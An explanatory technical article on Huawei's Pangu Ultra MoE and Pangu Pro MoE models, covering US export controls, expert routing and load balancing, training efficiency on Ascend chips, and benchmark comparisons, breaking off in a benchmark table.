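# Pangu Ultra MoE and Pangu Pro MoE: Huawei's mixture-of-experts models of 2025

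## The two models and the problem of uneven expert load

Pangu Ultra MoE and Pangu Pro MoE are large language models from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Both are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Ultra has 718 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training) and Pro has 72 billion. Huawei's Pangu team trained both on Ascend NPUs, the company's own AI accelerator chips, and published a technical report on each. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang, Yin, Wang and colleagues, 7 May 2025) describes how the team chose and trained a model of Ultra's size on these chips. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Tang, Li, Liu and colleagues, 27 May 2025) introduces a rule for choosing experts that gives every device the same amount of expert work.

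Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, speaks publicly for the Pro team and replied when a dispute over the model's origins broke out in July 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. In the same statement, the lab called Pro the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with the team's own publications. The Ultra report came out twenty days before Pro's, and its bibliography lists an April 2025 report on Pangu Ultra, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) that the team had also trained on Ascend.

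### Why Huawei trained on its own chips

Huawei has had little choice of hardware. The US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List effective 16 May 2019, so suppliers need a licence to send it most goods and technology subject to US export rules. In August 2020, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the terms with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, which listed 38 more affiliates and broadened the foreign direct product rule. That rule covers goods made outside the United States with US technology. Sellers of such goods need a licence if they know that Huawei is a party to the deal or that the goods will go into Huawei equipment. The rule therefore applies to both finished AI chips and the contract manufacture of Huawei's own designs.

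By the spring of 2025 other Chinese companies had similar trouble getting chips. Fortune (2025) reported in late April that they could not buy leading chips directly, and that Washington had just stopped Nvidia from selling them the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export rules. Huawei had launched its Ascend chips in 2018, and Caixin's *Huawei’s Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia’s Void in China* (2025) describes the company as central to China's push for self-reliance in AI. A report that thousands of Ascend chips can train a very large model is therefore good publicity for the chips, which is a reason to look closely at what its numbers measure.

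Six days after the Ultra report, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips whose design or production probably broke US rules, and warns that anyone who uses them without authorisation risks penalties. The Pangu team had simulated Ultra's design for the 910B. Fortune (2025) reported on 21 May that officials had soon softened the announcement and dropped a reference to use "anywhere in the world".

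Huawei has not benefited from the later easing of export rules for Chinese buyers. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, but no party to such a sale may be on the Entity List, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. BIS still enforces the older rules, and in June 2026 it announced that the German supplier Bosch would pay $36 million over unlicensed shipments to Huawei. In November BIS published a further rule aimed at remote use of restricted chips through data centres in third countries.

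### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers the token takes the form of a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, a list of several thousand numbers whose length is the model's hidden size. In an MoE layer a small component, the router, compares $\mathbf{h}$ with one learned vector per expert and so produces a score for each of the $N$ experts. The usual rule, top-K routing, keeps the $K$ highest scores and discards the rest. The layer's output $\mathbf{y}$ is then a weighted sum of what the experts compute:

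$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\mathbf{h})_i \, E_i(\mathbf{h}), \qquad G(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{Softmax}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h},\, K)\big)$$

Here $E_i(\mathbf{h})$ is the output of expert $i$, the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ holds the router's learned vectors, and $G(\mathbf{h})_i$ is the weight of expert $i$. TopK replaces all but the $K$ highest scores with minus infinity. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights of the $K$ chosen experts add up to 1 and the other weights are exactly 0. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $K$ is 2, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The other two get 0, so the model saves computation by not running them.

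The experts that the router chooses by score for each token are called routed experts. Both Pangu models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer adds their output to that of the routed experts.

An MoE model has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it occupies, and its activated parameters, those that take part in processing one token, largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires. *Pangu Pro MoE* gives enough of the model's dimensions to reconstruct both figures for Pro. If each expert consists of three matrices, as is common, it has about 20.6 million parameters. With 64 routed experts in each of 48 layers, the routed experts hold 63.4 billion of the model's 72 billion parameters. Each token uses 8 of the 64 in every layer, or 7.9 billion parameters. The shared experts add 4.0 billion, attention (the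 part of each layer that relates a token to the preceding text) 3.0 billion, and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers 1.6 billion. The total is 16.5 billion, which matches the published value. More than half of Pro's activated parameters are used for every token, whichever experts it is routed to, which is why Pro's activated share is so much larger than Ultra's.

| | Pangu Ultra MoE | Pangu Pro MoE |
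|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 718 billion | 72 billion (71.99) |
| Activated parameters per token | 39 billion | 16 billion (16.50) |
| Activated share | 5.4% | 22.9% |
| Layers | 61 | 48 |
| Hidden size | 7,680 | 5,120 |
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 256 | 64 |
| Routed experts activated per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts per MoE layer | 1 | 4 |
| Ascend NPUs used in training | about 6,000 | about 4,000 |
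| Training tokens | not stated | 13 trillion |

Ultra's missing token count matters because the computation needed for training depends on it as much as on the model's size. Huanqiu's *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践*, a Chinese news report on a further Huawei publication about the model, mentions stable training on more than 18 TB of data. Read literally, that is an amount of storage, which cannot be converted into tokens without knowing the text and how the model splits it.

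### Why one model occupies many devices

At two bytes per parameter, Ultra's weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes. Huawei therefore specifies at least 32 Ascend devices, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, in its deployment guide for the version released in October 2025, *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025). Training needs far more memory, since the devices must also store gradients (the corrections to each parameter), the optimizer's running records and the intermediate results of every layer.

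Engineers divide the work of training in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across devices. Pipeline parallelism gives each device a block of layers, and data pass from one device to the next. Data parallelism runs copies of the model on different portions of the training data and combines their gradients after each step. Expert parallelism (EP) stores different experts on different devices, so a token must travel to the device that holds its expert and the result must travel back. The Ultra team used all four methods, splitting matrices outside the experts into eight slices, the layers into sixteen pipeline stages, and each layer's 256 experts into 32 groups of eight.

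All this traffic and coordination takes time in which the chips are not doing useful arithmetic. The usual yardstick for the loss is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own computation:

$$\mathrm{MFU} = \frac{\text{operations the model needs per token} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second per chip}}$$

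MFU falls when devices wait or repeat work. If a device recomputes an intermediate result to save memory, the extra operations take time but do not count in the numerator.

The Ultra team reports an MFU of 30.0% at 1.46 million tokens per second but does not define how it counts operations. The common rule of thumb for training is six operations per activated parameter per token. With 39 billion activated parameters and 6,000 chips, that is about 57 trillion operations per second per chip. *Pangu Pro MoE* gives a peak of 256 trillion for the accelerators that trained Pro. If Ultra's chips had the same peak, the MFU would be 22%. The rule of thumb leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so a fuller count would be higher, and 30% is plausible. But MFU figures from different teams are comparable only if the teams count operations and state peak speeds in the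 same way.

### The busiest device sets the pace

Top-K routing selects experts by score alone, regardless of which device stores them. The Pangu Pro MoE paper gives the example of a layer with 24 experts on four devices, six on each, where the router picks eight experts for a token. An even split would use two experts per device, but in the example the router picks none from Device 1 and four from Device 2.

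The layer cannot produce its output until all eight expert computations finish. If each takes one unit of time, Device 2 needs four units, whereas an even split would need two. The layer therefore runs at half the possible speed, and the four devices are idle for half of their combined time. This delay, known as the straggler problem, recurs at every MoE layer in both the forward and backward passes of training, and it also slows the model's answers when it is in use. An overloaded device may also run out of memory, because it must hold the data for all the tokens it receives.

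The split is usually uneven. If the router drew eight of the 24 experts at random, only about 7% of draws would put exactly two on each device. But devices process tokens in batches, and these imbalances tend to average out over a large batch. They do the most harm when batches are small, as they can be when a model serves only a few users.

If the router consistently favours some experts, the imbalance does not average out however large the batch, and the devices that hold those experts are overloaded step after step. The designers do want some unevenness. The Ultra team measured how often the trained model used each expert on several sets of test questions. Use was far from even, in a pattern that differed between sets, and the unevenness grew in the deeper layers. The team regards this as specialisation that improves the model. A router required to use all experts equally for every kind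 of text would have to send some tokens to experts that suit them less well, so choosing the best experts conflicts with keeping the load even.

In the extreme case, the router's preference for certain experts leads to routing collapse, where only a few experts take part in the computation. The formula above suggests how this can happen. An expert with weight 0 contributes nothing to the output, so it receives no correction from that token and does not improve. The experts that the router already prefers get most of the training, become more useful, and attract still more tokens. Collapse would harm a model even on a single enormous device, because its unused parameters would still take up memory, whereas stragglers only slow it down.

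The Pangu team dealt with imbalance differently in the two models. Ultra's router can pick any eight of the 256 experts, and the team corrects imbalance during training with an auxiliary loss (a penalty that pushes the router towards an even spread) and a planner that moves experts between devices when the load shifts. Pro uses Mixture of Grouped Experts (MoGE), which prevents imbalance between devices by dividing the experts into equal groups, typically one per device, and having every token use the same number from each group. In the 24-expert example, each device would then perform exactly two computations, but the router would have less choice. It would have to replace two of the four high-scoring experts on Device 2 with two lower-scoring ones on Device 1.

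## Pangu Ultra MoE: designing and training a 718-billion-parameter model on Ascend chips

Training a 700-billion-parameter model several times to choose its number of layers is impractical. The Pangu team instead trained small pilot models to see which kind of MoE layer learns best, then used a simulator to estimate which full-size model would run fastest on Ascend chips.

### Choosing the shape

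The pilot model in *Pangu Ultra MoE* has about 20 billion parameters and activates 1.6 billion per token. The team varied the number of experts while keeping the number of activated parameters constant. Training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, was clearly lower with 256 experts than with 64 or 128, but using 512 reduced it little further. In another pilot, using eight routed experts and one shared expert per token worked slightly better than using nine routed experts and no shared one. Ultra therefore has 256 routed experts and one shared expert in each MoE layer, a choice that assumes these rankings still hold for a model 36 times as large.

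For the overall shape, the team began with a rule that earlier researchers had fitted to language models in general. It relates the hidden size $d$ to the number of layers $L$:

$$\ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555\,L$$

For 61 layers, the rule gives a hidden size of about 4,600, far below Ultra's 7,680. The team used the rule only to narrow the search, and about 10,000 configurations still remained.

The simulator takes a model's dimensions, a way of dividing the work among devices, and a description of the Ascend 910B (arithmetic speed, memory, bandwidth and delays). It estimates how long each matrix multiplication, memory access and transfer will take, then adds up the times, allowing for operations that can run at the same time. It uses the total, which is the time to process one batch of data, to calculate throughput and MFU.

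The team checked the simulator against two real runs. For a six-layer test model on 128 chips, it predicted 3.03 seconds for a forward and backward pass that took 3.40. For Ultra on about 6,000 chips, it predicted 15.49 seconds against a measured 17.20. Only the test model could have informed the design, since the team made the second comparison after training Ultra. That test model was also a poor stand-in, with four very large experts per layer where Ultra has 256 small ones. (The team puts it at 4.2 billion parameters, but its stated dimensions imply at least 29 billion.)

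Both predictions are about 10% too short because the simulator assumes perfectly even work and perfectly hidden communication. The team argues that an error common to all candidates does not change their ranking. But two runs cannot establish that the error is the same for every shape, and differences in error could change the ranking, since changes in hidden size moved the predicted throughput by only 4% to 25%. Simulators can be more accurate on easier cases, such as dense models, which have no experts whose load could vary. *MoFa* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on 128 GPUs and 97.65% on 1,024 for the dense model LLaMA2-70B.

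The winning design has 61 layers, a hidden size of 7,680 and 256 routed experts. According to the simulator, it trains nearly 15% faster than the same model with 66 layers. The team says it chose the design to suit Ascend chips, which have a lot of arithmetic power relative to their bandwidth, so wide layers make fuller use of them. The chips' matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, and dimensions that are multiples of 256 still divide into such blocks after the work is split among devices. All eight finalists meet that condition, so it doesn't explain why this one won. The number of experts is easier to explain, because 256 experts divide evenly over 32 devices, whereas the 240 in two other finalists do not.

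The result is very close to DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 also has 61 layers, 256 routed experts of the same inner width (2,048), one shared expert, and eight routed experts per token. Its hidden size is 7,168, and one of the team's eight finalists matches it in all these dimensions. Ultra's hidden size is 7.1% larger, which accounts for all of its extra parameters (DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion times 1.071 is 719 billion). All eight finalists also use DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing a compressed record of the preceding text. The search thus adapted a proven design to Ascend chips.

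### Balancing the load without dropping tokens

During training, the auxiliary loss adds a penalty for uneven load to the prediction error. For $T$ tokens, $N$ experts and $K$ choices per token, the penalty is

$$\ell = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{N}{KT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\{\text{token } t \text{ selects expert } i\}, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{i,t}$$

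Here $f_i$ is the load of expert $i$ relative to an even share, $s_{i,t}$ is the router's score for expert $i$ on token $t$, and $p_i$ is the average of those scores. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the scores for each token add up to 1, a perfectly even load gives a sum of 1. If there are four experts and the router sends every token to the first with an average score of 0.7, then $f_1$ is 4, the other loads are 0, and the sum rises to 2.8. Training reduces the sum by lowering the scores of overused experts.

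How far experts can specialise depends partly on which tokens count towards $f_i$. If a batch contains one sequence of computer code and one of medical text, and each sequence is balanced separately, the router must send some code to experts that are good at medicine. If the two are counted together, each text can go to the experts that suit it and the total may still be even. Counting over more sequences leaves more room for specialisation, but it allows larger imbalances within any one sequence.

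| Scope of the count | Tokens counted together | Sequences, at Ultra's initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | $T$ | 1 |
| Micro-batch (the data a device processes at one time) | micro-batch size × $T$ | 2 |
| EP group (devices that together hold a full set of experts) | EP × micro-batch size × $T$ | 8 |
| Data-parallel group (all copies of the model) | DP × micro-batch size × $T$ | about 95 |

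On the 20-billion-parameter pilot, the team tried these scopes with $\alpha$ at 0.01 and 0.0001. The stronger penalty kept the load nearly even but worsened the model's predictions. The widest scope gave the best predictions, but it requires summing counts over far more devices, which the team expected to slow training. With the weaker penalty, the EP group scope did almost as well, and the team recommends it as a compromise. DeepSeek-V3 handles the same trade-off with a separate bias for each expert, adjusted over the long run, and a weak penalty within each sequence.

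Many earlier MoE models dropped excess tokens. Each expert has a fixed capacity, and a token that arrives after the expert is full skips it and passes unchanged to the next layer. This limits the work of the busiest device. The team tested a capacity of 1.5 times the even share on the pilot model. Training without dropping gave a loss about 0.008 lower with 64 experts and 0.017 lower with 256. The pilot dropped about 6% of tokens, and the 718-billion-parameter model dropped about 8% at the same capacity. The team concluded that dropping does more harm in larger models and decided to process every token. However, it measured the effect on loss only at 20 billion parameters and inferred the effect in larger models from the drop rate.

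That decision means any imbalance the penalty fails to remove still affects the devices, so the team also moves experts between devices during training. A planner uses each expert's average load over recent steps to forecast its load, then looks for a placement that spreads the work evenly. If one device holds experts with loads of 9 and 8 and another holds experts with loads of 2 and 1, the layer has to wait for the first device to finish 17 units of work. Swapping the experts with loads of 8 and 1 gives each device 10 units without changing the router's choices.

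Moving an expert means sending its parameters and optimizer state over the network, so the system moves experts only in layers where the imbalance has grown. The team reports that the method removes 80% to 90% of the imbalance between devices and raises MFU by a tenth. It works because loads change slowly from step to step, and it cannot correct a sudden change within one batch.

A loose penalty could leave most routed experts contributing little. To check for this, the team compared the outputs of the routed and shared experts and found them similar in size in nearly every layer. It also found few pairs of experts that the router often selected together, which suggests that the experts are not redundant.

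### Reducing the time that chips spend waiting

**Communication.** An Ascend server, or node, holds eight chips connected by fast links, while the links between nodes are much slower. Each full set of 256 experts occupies 32 chips, or four nodes. The standard method sends a separate copy of each token to each of its eight experts, often over the slow links. The team instead sends one copy to each of the other three nodes, where the chips pass it on over the fast links to the experts that need it. By the team's formulas, this reduces the traffic between nodes from eight copies per token to three. The total rises from eight copies to eleven, although the team describes it as lower. The extra copies travel over the fast links. Little of the traffic between nodes is wasted, since each node would hold at least one of a token's eight experts about 90% of the time if the router chose experts at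 random.

The remaining transfers can run while the chips compute. Micro-batches are independent, so a device can do the forward computation for one while the network carries data for the backward pass of another. The long transfers between nodes run during the computation of attention and the routed experts, and the short ones within a node run during that of the router and the shared expert. The backward pass computes two corrections for each expert, one to pass back to the preceding layer and one for the expert's own weights. The preceding layer cannot proceed without the first, but the second is not needed immediately, so the team postpones calculating it until the device would otherwise be idle. The team reports that 95% of communication overlaps with computation.

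**Pipeline gaps.** With the layers spread over sixteen stages, late stages wait at the start of each step for the first data to reach them. The backward pass runs from the last stage to the first, so late stages also finish first and have nothing to do at the end. Giving each stage two short blocks of layers instead of one long one shortens the wait. For $p$ stages, $m$ micro-batches and $v$ blocks per stage, the idle share is

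$$\frac{(p-1)/v}{m + (p-1)/v}$$

The team says that the idle share fell from 18.98% to 10.49%. It probably calculated these values rather than measured them, because the formula gives almost the same ones for 64 micro-batches. The blocks also have to take equally long. Ultra has an extra layer that learns to predict one token further ahead, and this layer and the final output step together take as long as two and a half ordinary layers. The team split this work between the last two of the 32 blocks, leaving room there for one ordinary layer. If the other 30 blocks hold two layers each, the total is 61.

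**Memory.** Recomputing a whole layer's results for the backward pass saves memory but repeats a lot of arithmetic. The team recomputes only selected items:

- the parts of attention that it can rebuild from MLA's compressed record
- the copies of tokens sorted by expert, which take up the most memory
- the output of a simple function inside each expert, which costs little time to recompute

Some expert outputs would take a lot of computation to reproduce, so the system stores them in the server's main memory and fetches them back shortly before it needs them.

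Each chip receives its instructions from an ordinary processor in the server, called the host. In an MoE layer, the host needs the number of tokens going to each expert before it can start the transfer, and the chip used to sit idle until the host had those counts. The team rescheduled a long matrix multiplication to run during that time. It also removed operations that force chips to wait for one another, because a random delay in one server can hold up the entire cluster, and merged groups of small operations into single operations to reduce memory traffic.

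| Method added | Cumulative gain in MFU | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlap of communication and computation | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Host optimisation | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Merged operations | 58.7% | 30.0% |

The host optimisation adds 16% to the MFU of the preceding step, about as much as the memory methods. These shares depend on the order in which the team added the methods. The table doesn't list the 10% gain from moving experts separately, so it is unclear where that gain fits. The starting and final MFU are also not entirely comparable, because the team reports the first for about 4,000 chips and the second for about 6,000.

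### Speed, training time and later figures

Throughput rose from 0.61 million tokens per second on the smaller cluster to 1.46 million on the larger one. Per chip, it rose from about 153 to 243 tokens per second, or 1.6 times, in line with the gain in MFU. Other published figures are also consistent with each other. At 1.46 million tokens per second, the measured pass of 17.2 seconds covers about 25 million tokens. A cluster of 6,144 chips would hold 48 copies of the model, each processing 64 micro-batches of two sequences. Dividing the tokens among those sequences gives about 4,090 per sequence, close to the common length of 4,096.

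This agreement does not settle the absolute level of MFU, which depends on which operations a team counts. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with newer Ascend systems, counts only activated experts and only the half of attention that links tokens to earlier ones. If Ultra has attention heads of the same size as DeepSeek-V3's, sequences of 4,096 tokens, and chips with a peak of 256 trillion operations per second, its MFU would be about 25% under that rule and 28% if all of attention counted. The extra prediction layer or a different peak speed might explain the remaining gap to 30%.

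At the reported speed, training on a trillion tokens takes about eight days. The number of tokens used to train Ultra is unknown, and Huawei didn't include it when announcing the open version in October 2025. With the 13 trillion tokens used for Pro, training would have taken 103 days and about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the usual rule of thumb. If the "18TB" in Huanqiu's article means 18 trillion tokens, the figures would be 143 days and $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

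The same article, from the end of May 2025, reports that Huawei had raised MFU from 30% to 41% in less than a month, on a cluster of about 10,000 chips. It attributes the gain to better overlap and memory management, further work on host delays, and reordering the data to even out attention work between copies of the model. If Huawei counted operations as before, each chip would process 37% more tokens. The new MFU is still below that of Huawei's dense Pangu Ultra, which reached over 52% on 8,192 chips according to besthub.dev's *Huawei Pangu Ultra*. A dense model doesn't send tokens to experts, so the gap gives a rough idea of how much that traffic lowers MFU. For the newer openPangu-2.0, 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, cites a 30% gain in training efficiency on Ascend but no starting point, so the gain cannot be converted into MFU.

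Other teams have since trained very large models on Ascend chips. Liu et al. (2025) describe TeleChat3-MoE, a series of models with 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, trained on Ascend from start to finish. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 models and identifies the main obstacles as memory pressure, communication that doesn't overlap with computation, and inefficient basic operations. The Pangu team had worked on much the same problems.

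### Results against DeepSeek-R1

The team compared the chat version of Ultra with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on V3 and released in January 2025. Ultra's final training used three reasoning examples for every non-reasoning example.

| Benchmark | Subject | Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 70.0 | 70.0 |
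| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many fields | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| C-Eval | Chinese examination questions | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| C-SimpleQA | short factual questions in Chinese | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| MedQA | medicine | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| MedMCQA | medicine | 80.8 | 78.6 |

Ultra leads on seven of the report's twelve general benchmarks, ties on two and trails on three. It also leads on both medical tests. Most margins are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 1.5 points amounts to less than half a problem. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and chance alone gives each score an uncertainty of about three points. The largest lead is on C-SimpleQA, where DeepSeek's V3-0324, a model without R1's reasoning training, scores higher still, at 72.4.

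These are Huawei's own figures from May 2025. Of R1's scores on the general benchmarks, the team marks only the one for MBPP+, a programming test, as its own measurement. The others presumably come from published results, whose prompts and settings may have differed from those used for Ultra. The scores support the team's description of the two models as comparable, but they are too close, and the test conditions too uncertain, to show which is better.

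## Pangu Pro MoE: the same number of experts on every device

Ultra leaves the router free and corrects uneven load during training, whereas Pro's MoGE rule restricts the router itself.

### One expert from each group

Each MoE layer in Pro has 64 routed experts in 8 fixed groups of 8. As *Pangu Pro MoE* describes it, the layer handles a token in five steps:

1. The router scores all 64 experts.
2. One softmax over all 64 scores turns them into weights.
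3. Within each group, the router keeps the expert with the highest weight and sets the other seven weights to 0.
4. The eight chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.
5. The layer adds the output of the four shared experts.

For $M$ groups and $K$ experts per token, the rule is

$$\mathbf{s} = \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h}), \qquad G'(\mathbf{h}) = \big(\mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{s}_1, K'), \ldots, \mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{s}_M, K')\big), \qquad K' = \frac{K}{M}$$

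where $\mathbf{s}_j$ holds the weights of group $j$ and TopK now sets everything outside the top $K'$ to 0. In Pro, $K'$ is 1.

In the earlier example, four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and top-2 routing picks the first two. If the first two form one group and the last two another, MoGE picks the first and the third, with weights of 0.64 and 0.09. The second expert drops out although its weight was 0.24. The third needs as much computation as the first but adds little to the output. A forced choice of a low-scoring expert therefore does limited damage but wastes much of the computation.

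### What the rule guarantees and what it gives up

The team measures uneven load with an Imbalance Score. If device $i$ performs $T_i(X)$ expert computations for a batch $X$ of $|X|$ tokens, the score is

$$\mathrm{IS}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\Big[\max_i T_i(X) - \min_i T_i(X)\Big]$$

In the earlier example with 24 experts, one device performs four computations for a token and another performs none, so the score is 4. Under Pro's rule, if each device holds one whole group, it performs exactly one computation per token, so the score is 0 for any text. The score is also always 0 if each device holds two or four whole groups, but this is not guaranteed if a group is split between devices.

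There are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 experts from 64. MoGE allows $8^8$, or 16,777,216, of them, about 0.38%. This is also the probability that eight experts drawn at random would include exactly one from each group, so without the rule a single token's experts are almost never spread evenly over eight devices. The team simulated random routing for batches of 16 tokens and found some imbalance nearly every time.

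Random imbalance shrinks as batches grow. In the simulation, the busiest of eight devices has about a third more work than the average with 16 tokens, but only 6% more with 456 tokens and 2% more with 4,096. The simulation doesn't account for real routers consistently sending more tokens to certain experts.

The rule also excludes more than 99% of the possible sets of experts, including many whose loads would even out over a batch, because MoGE requires equal loads across devices for every token. The restriction probably does less harm than that percentage suggests. Nearly 17 million sets remain in each layer, and the experts are trained under the rule from the start, so experts that complement each other can develop in different groups.

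The rule doesn't determine which expert the router picks within a group. The router could pick the same one in each group every time, which would give an Imbalance Score of 0 but leave 56 of the 64 experts untrained. The team therefore kept an auxiliary loss like Ultra's, calculated over a batch. Computing it from the softmax over all 64 experts worked better than doing so separately for each group. In the trained model, the experts within a group receive nearly equal shares of general web text, with slightly larger differences in the deeper layers.

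### Why imbalance in training fell by half

The team reports that imbalance in training fell by "over 50%", though it should have disappeared if MoGE balances the load perfectly. The team measured imbalance as the largest difference between devices in the time taken to sort tokens by expert and perform the first matrix multiplication inside the experts.

Devices that process the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. According to *TEMPO* (2026), an expert on a GPU takes about as long to process one token as roughly 160, because loading its weights takes most of the time. A device with 160 tokens for a single expert therefore needs about one unit of time, while a device with 20 tokens for each of eight experts needs about eight, even though their loads are equal by the Imbalance Score.

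The training layout may be another reason. The team used tensor parallelism of 8 and expert parallelism of 2, but does not describe where it placed Pro's experts. In *Pangu Ultra MoE*, the team kept each expert whole and spread the experts over all the devices in both dimensions. If it did the same for Pro, the 64 experts would have occupied 16 devices, four on each, with every group split between two devices. Each token would then have sent work to only one device in each pair, and balance would again have depended on the auxiliary loss. If the team instead cut every expert into eight slices, each device would have held slices of four whole groups, and each token would have used exactly the same number of slices on every device.

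The team also doesn't say which model or routing rule the 50% refers to. It reports a 35% relative gain in MFU for Pro, but attributes that to a better layout and to methods developed for Ultra. It never compares MoGE with top-K routing in models of equal size trained on the same data.

The most relevant evidence for MoGE is a comparison with DeepSeek-V2, whose busiest expert handles up to 30% of tokens, while each expert in Pro handles about 12.5%. This evidence is weak because DeepSeek-V2 is a different model and the comparison covers only the first MoE layer, where Pro uses its experts most evenly. The comparison also measures the load on individual experts, which MoGE does not control within a group. Pro's even distribution in that layer owes at least as much to the auxiliary loss as to MoGE.

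### Speed in use

The team chose Pro's dimensions for fast inference. It used a simulator to compare candidates with 60 to 80 billion parameters on two Ascend products, the 800I A2 and the slower 300I Duo. It then measured Pro and two dense models on four 800I A2 cards, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. For Pro, it stored weights and intermediate values in eight bits.

| Model | Sequences in batch | Time per output token (ms) | Output tokens per second per card |
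|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | 1 | 18.44 | 14 |
| 32B dense | 1 | 16.26 | 15 |
| 72B dense | 1 | 26.88 | 9 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 456 | 99.31 | 1,148 |
| 32B dense | 336 | 86.34 | 973 |
| 72B dense | 228 | 97.74 | 583 |
| Pangu Pro MoE with multi-token prediction | 584 | 95.56 | 1,528 |

The figures are consistent, since 456 tokens every 0.09931 seconds across four cards is 1,148 tokens per second per card. That is 97% more than the 72B model and 18% more than the 32B model, but the 32B model ran with a smaller batch and a shorter delay. If its delay kept rising linearly with batch size, it would reach about 1,000 tokens per second per card at Pro's delay, which would cut Pro's lead to 15%.

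With a single sequence, Pro is slower than the 32B model although it uses half as many parameters per token. Comparing the two dense models gives a rough estimate of how long reading weights takes. The larger has 40 billion more parameters to read from memory and takes 10.6 ms longer, or 0.27 ms per billion. At that rate, reading weights takes about 8.5 ms of the 32B model's time and 4.4 ms of Pro's. Everything else takes about 8 ms in the 32B model and 14 ms in Pro. The difference probably comes from work that a dense model doesn't require, such as routing, sorting tokens and running many small matrix multiplications. A large batch spreads this fixed overhead over many tokens, and Pro then benefits from needing less arithmetic per token.

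The figure of 1,528 depends on multi-token prediction, in which an extra module predicts further tokens and the main model checks them together. Each correct prediction saves a pass through the main model. The team reached this speed "at a high acceptance rate", which it does not specify. It tested the dense models without multi-token prediction, so 1,148 is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

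Pro has a larger advantage when processing prompts, at 4,828 tokens per second per card against 3,390 for the 32B model and 1,596 for the 72B model. On the 300I Duo, Pro generates 201 tokens per second per card with 80 sequences, or 321 with multi-token prediction. The team calls Pro's cost-performance ratio on this card excellent but gives no prices and no speeds for other models on it. The team's layout for the 300I Duo keeps MoGE's groups whole, with two groups shared by each pair of chips.

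None of these measurements isolates the effect of MoGE, because any MoE model activating 16 billion parameters has an advantage over a dense one. An ungrouped version of Pro might have come close to Pro's result in the large-batch test. With 456 sequences, each expert receives 57 tokens on average, well below the threshold in *TEMPO*. If Ascend chips behave similarly, most of the time each card takes to run its experts goes to loading weights, and the ungrouped version would also load nearly all the experts.

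### Training and benchmark results

Pro was trained on 13 trillion tokens in three phases. By the usual rule of thumb, the training would have taken about seven weeks at an MFU of 30%, like Ultra's.

| Phase | Tokens | Sequence length | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9.6 trillion | 4K | broad knowledge, including industrial text |
| Reasoning | 3 trillion | 32K | science, mathematics, code and synthetic worked solutions |
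| Annealing | 0.4 trillion | 32K | the best and hardest material, about 20% of it in the form of instructions |

The team used fine-tuned Pangu models to grade every document for qualities such as cleanliness and educational value, and sorted the data into 188 categories. It then fine-tuned Pro with the same proportion of reasoning examples as Ultra and merged versions of the model saved at different points in that run.

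The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that earned more than the average reward. When all the answers earned the same reward, the team excluded them from the update because there was no way to tell which was better. The team also chose the mix of prompts by difficulty, because the model learns little from prompts it always or never solves.

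The natural rival is Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba with twice Pro's activated parameters and less than half its total.

| Benchmark | Subject | Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many fields | 82.6 | 78.6 |
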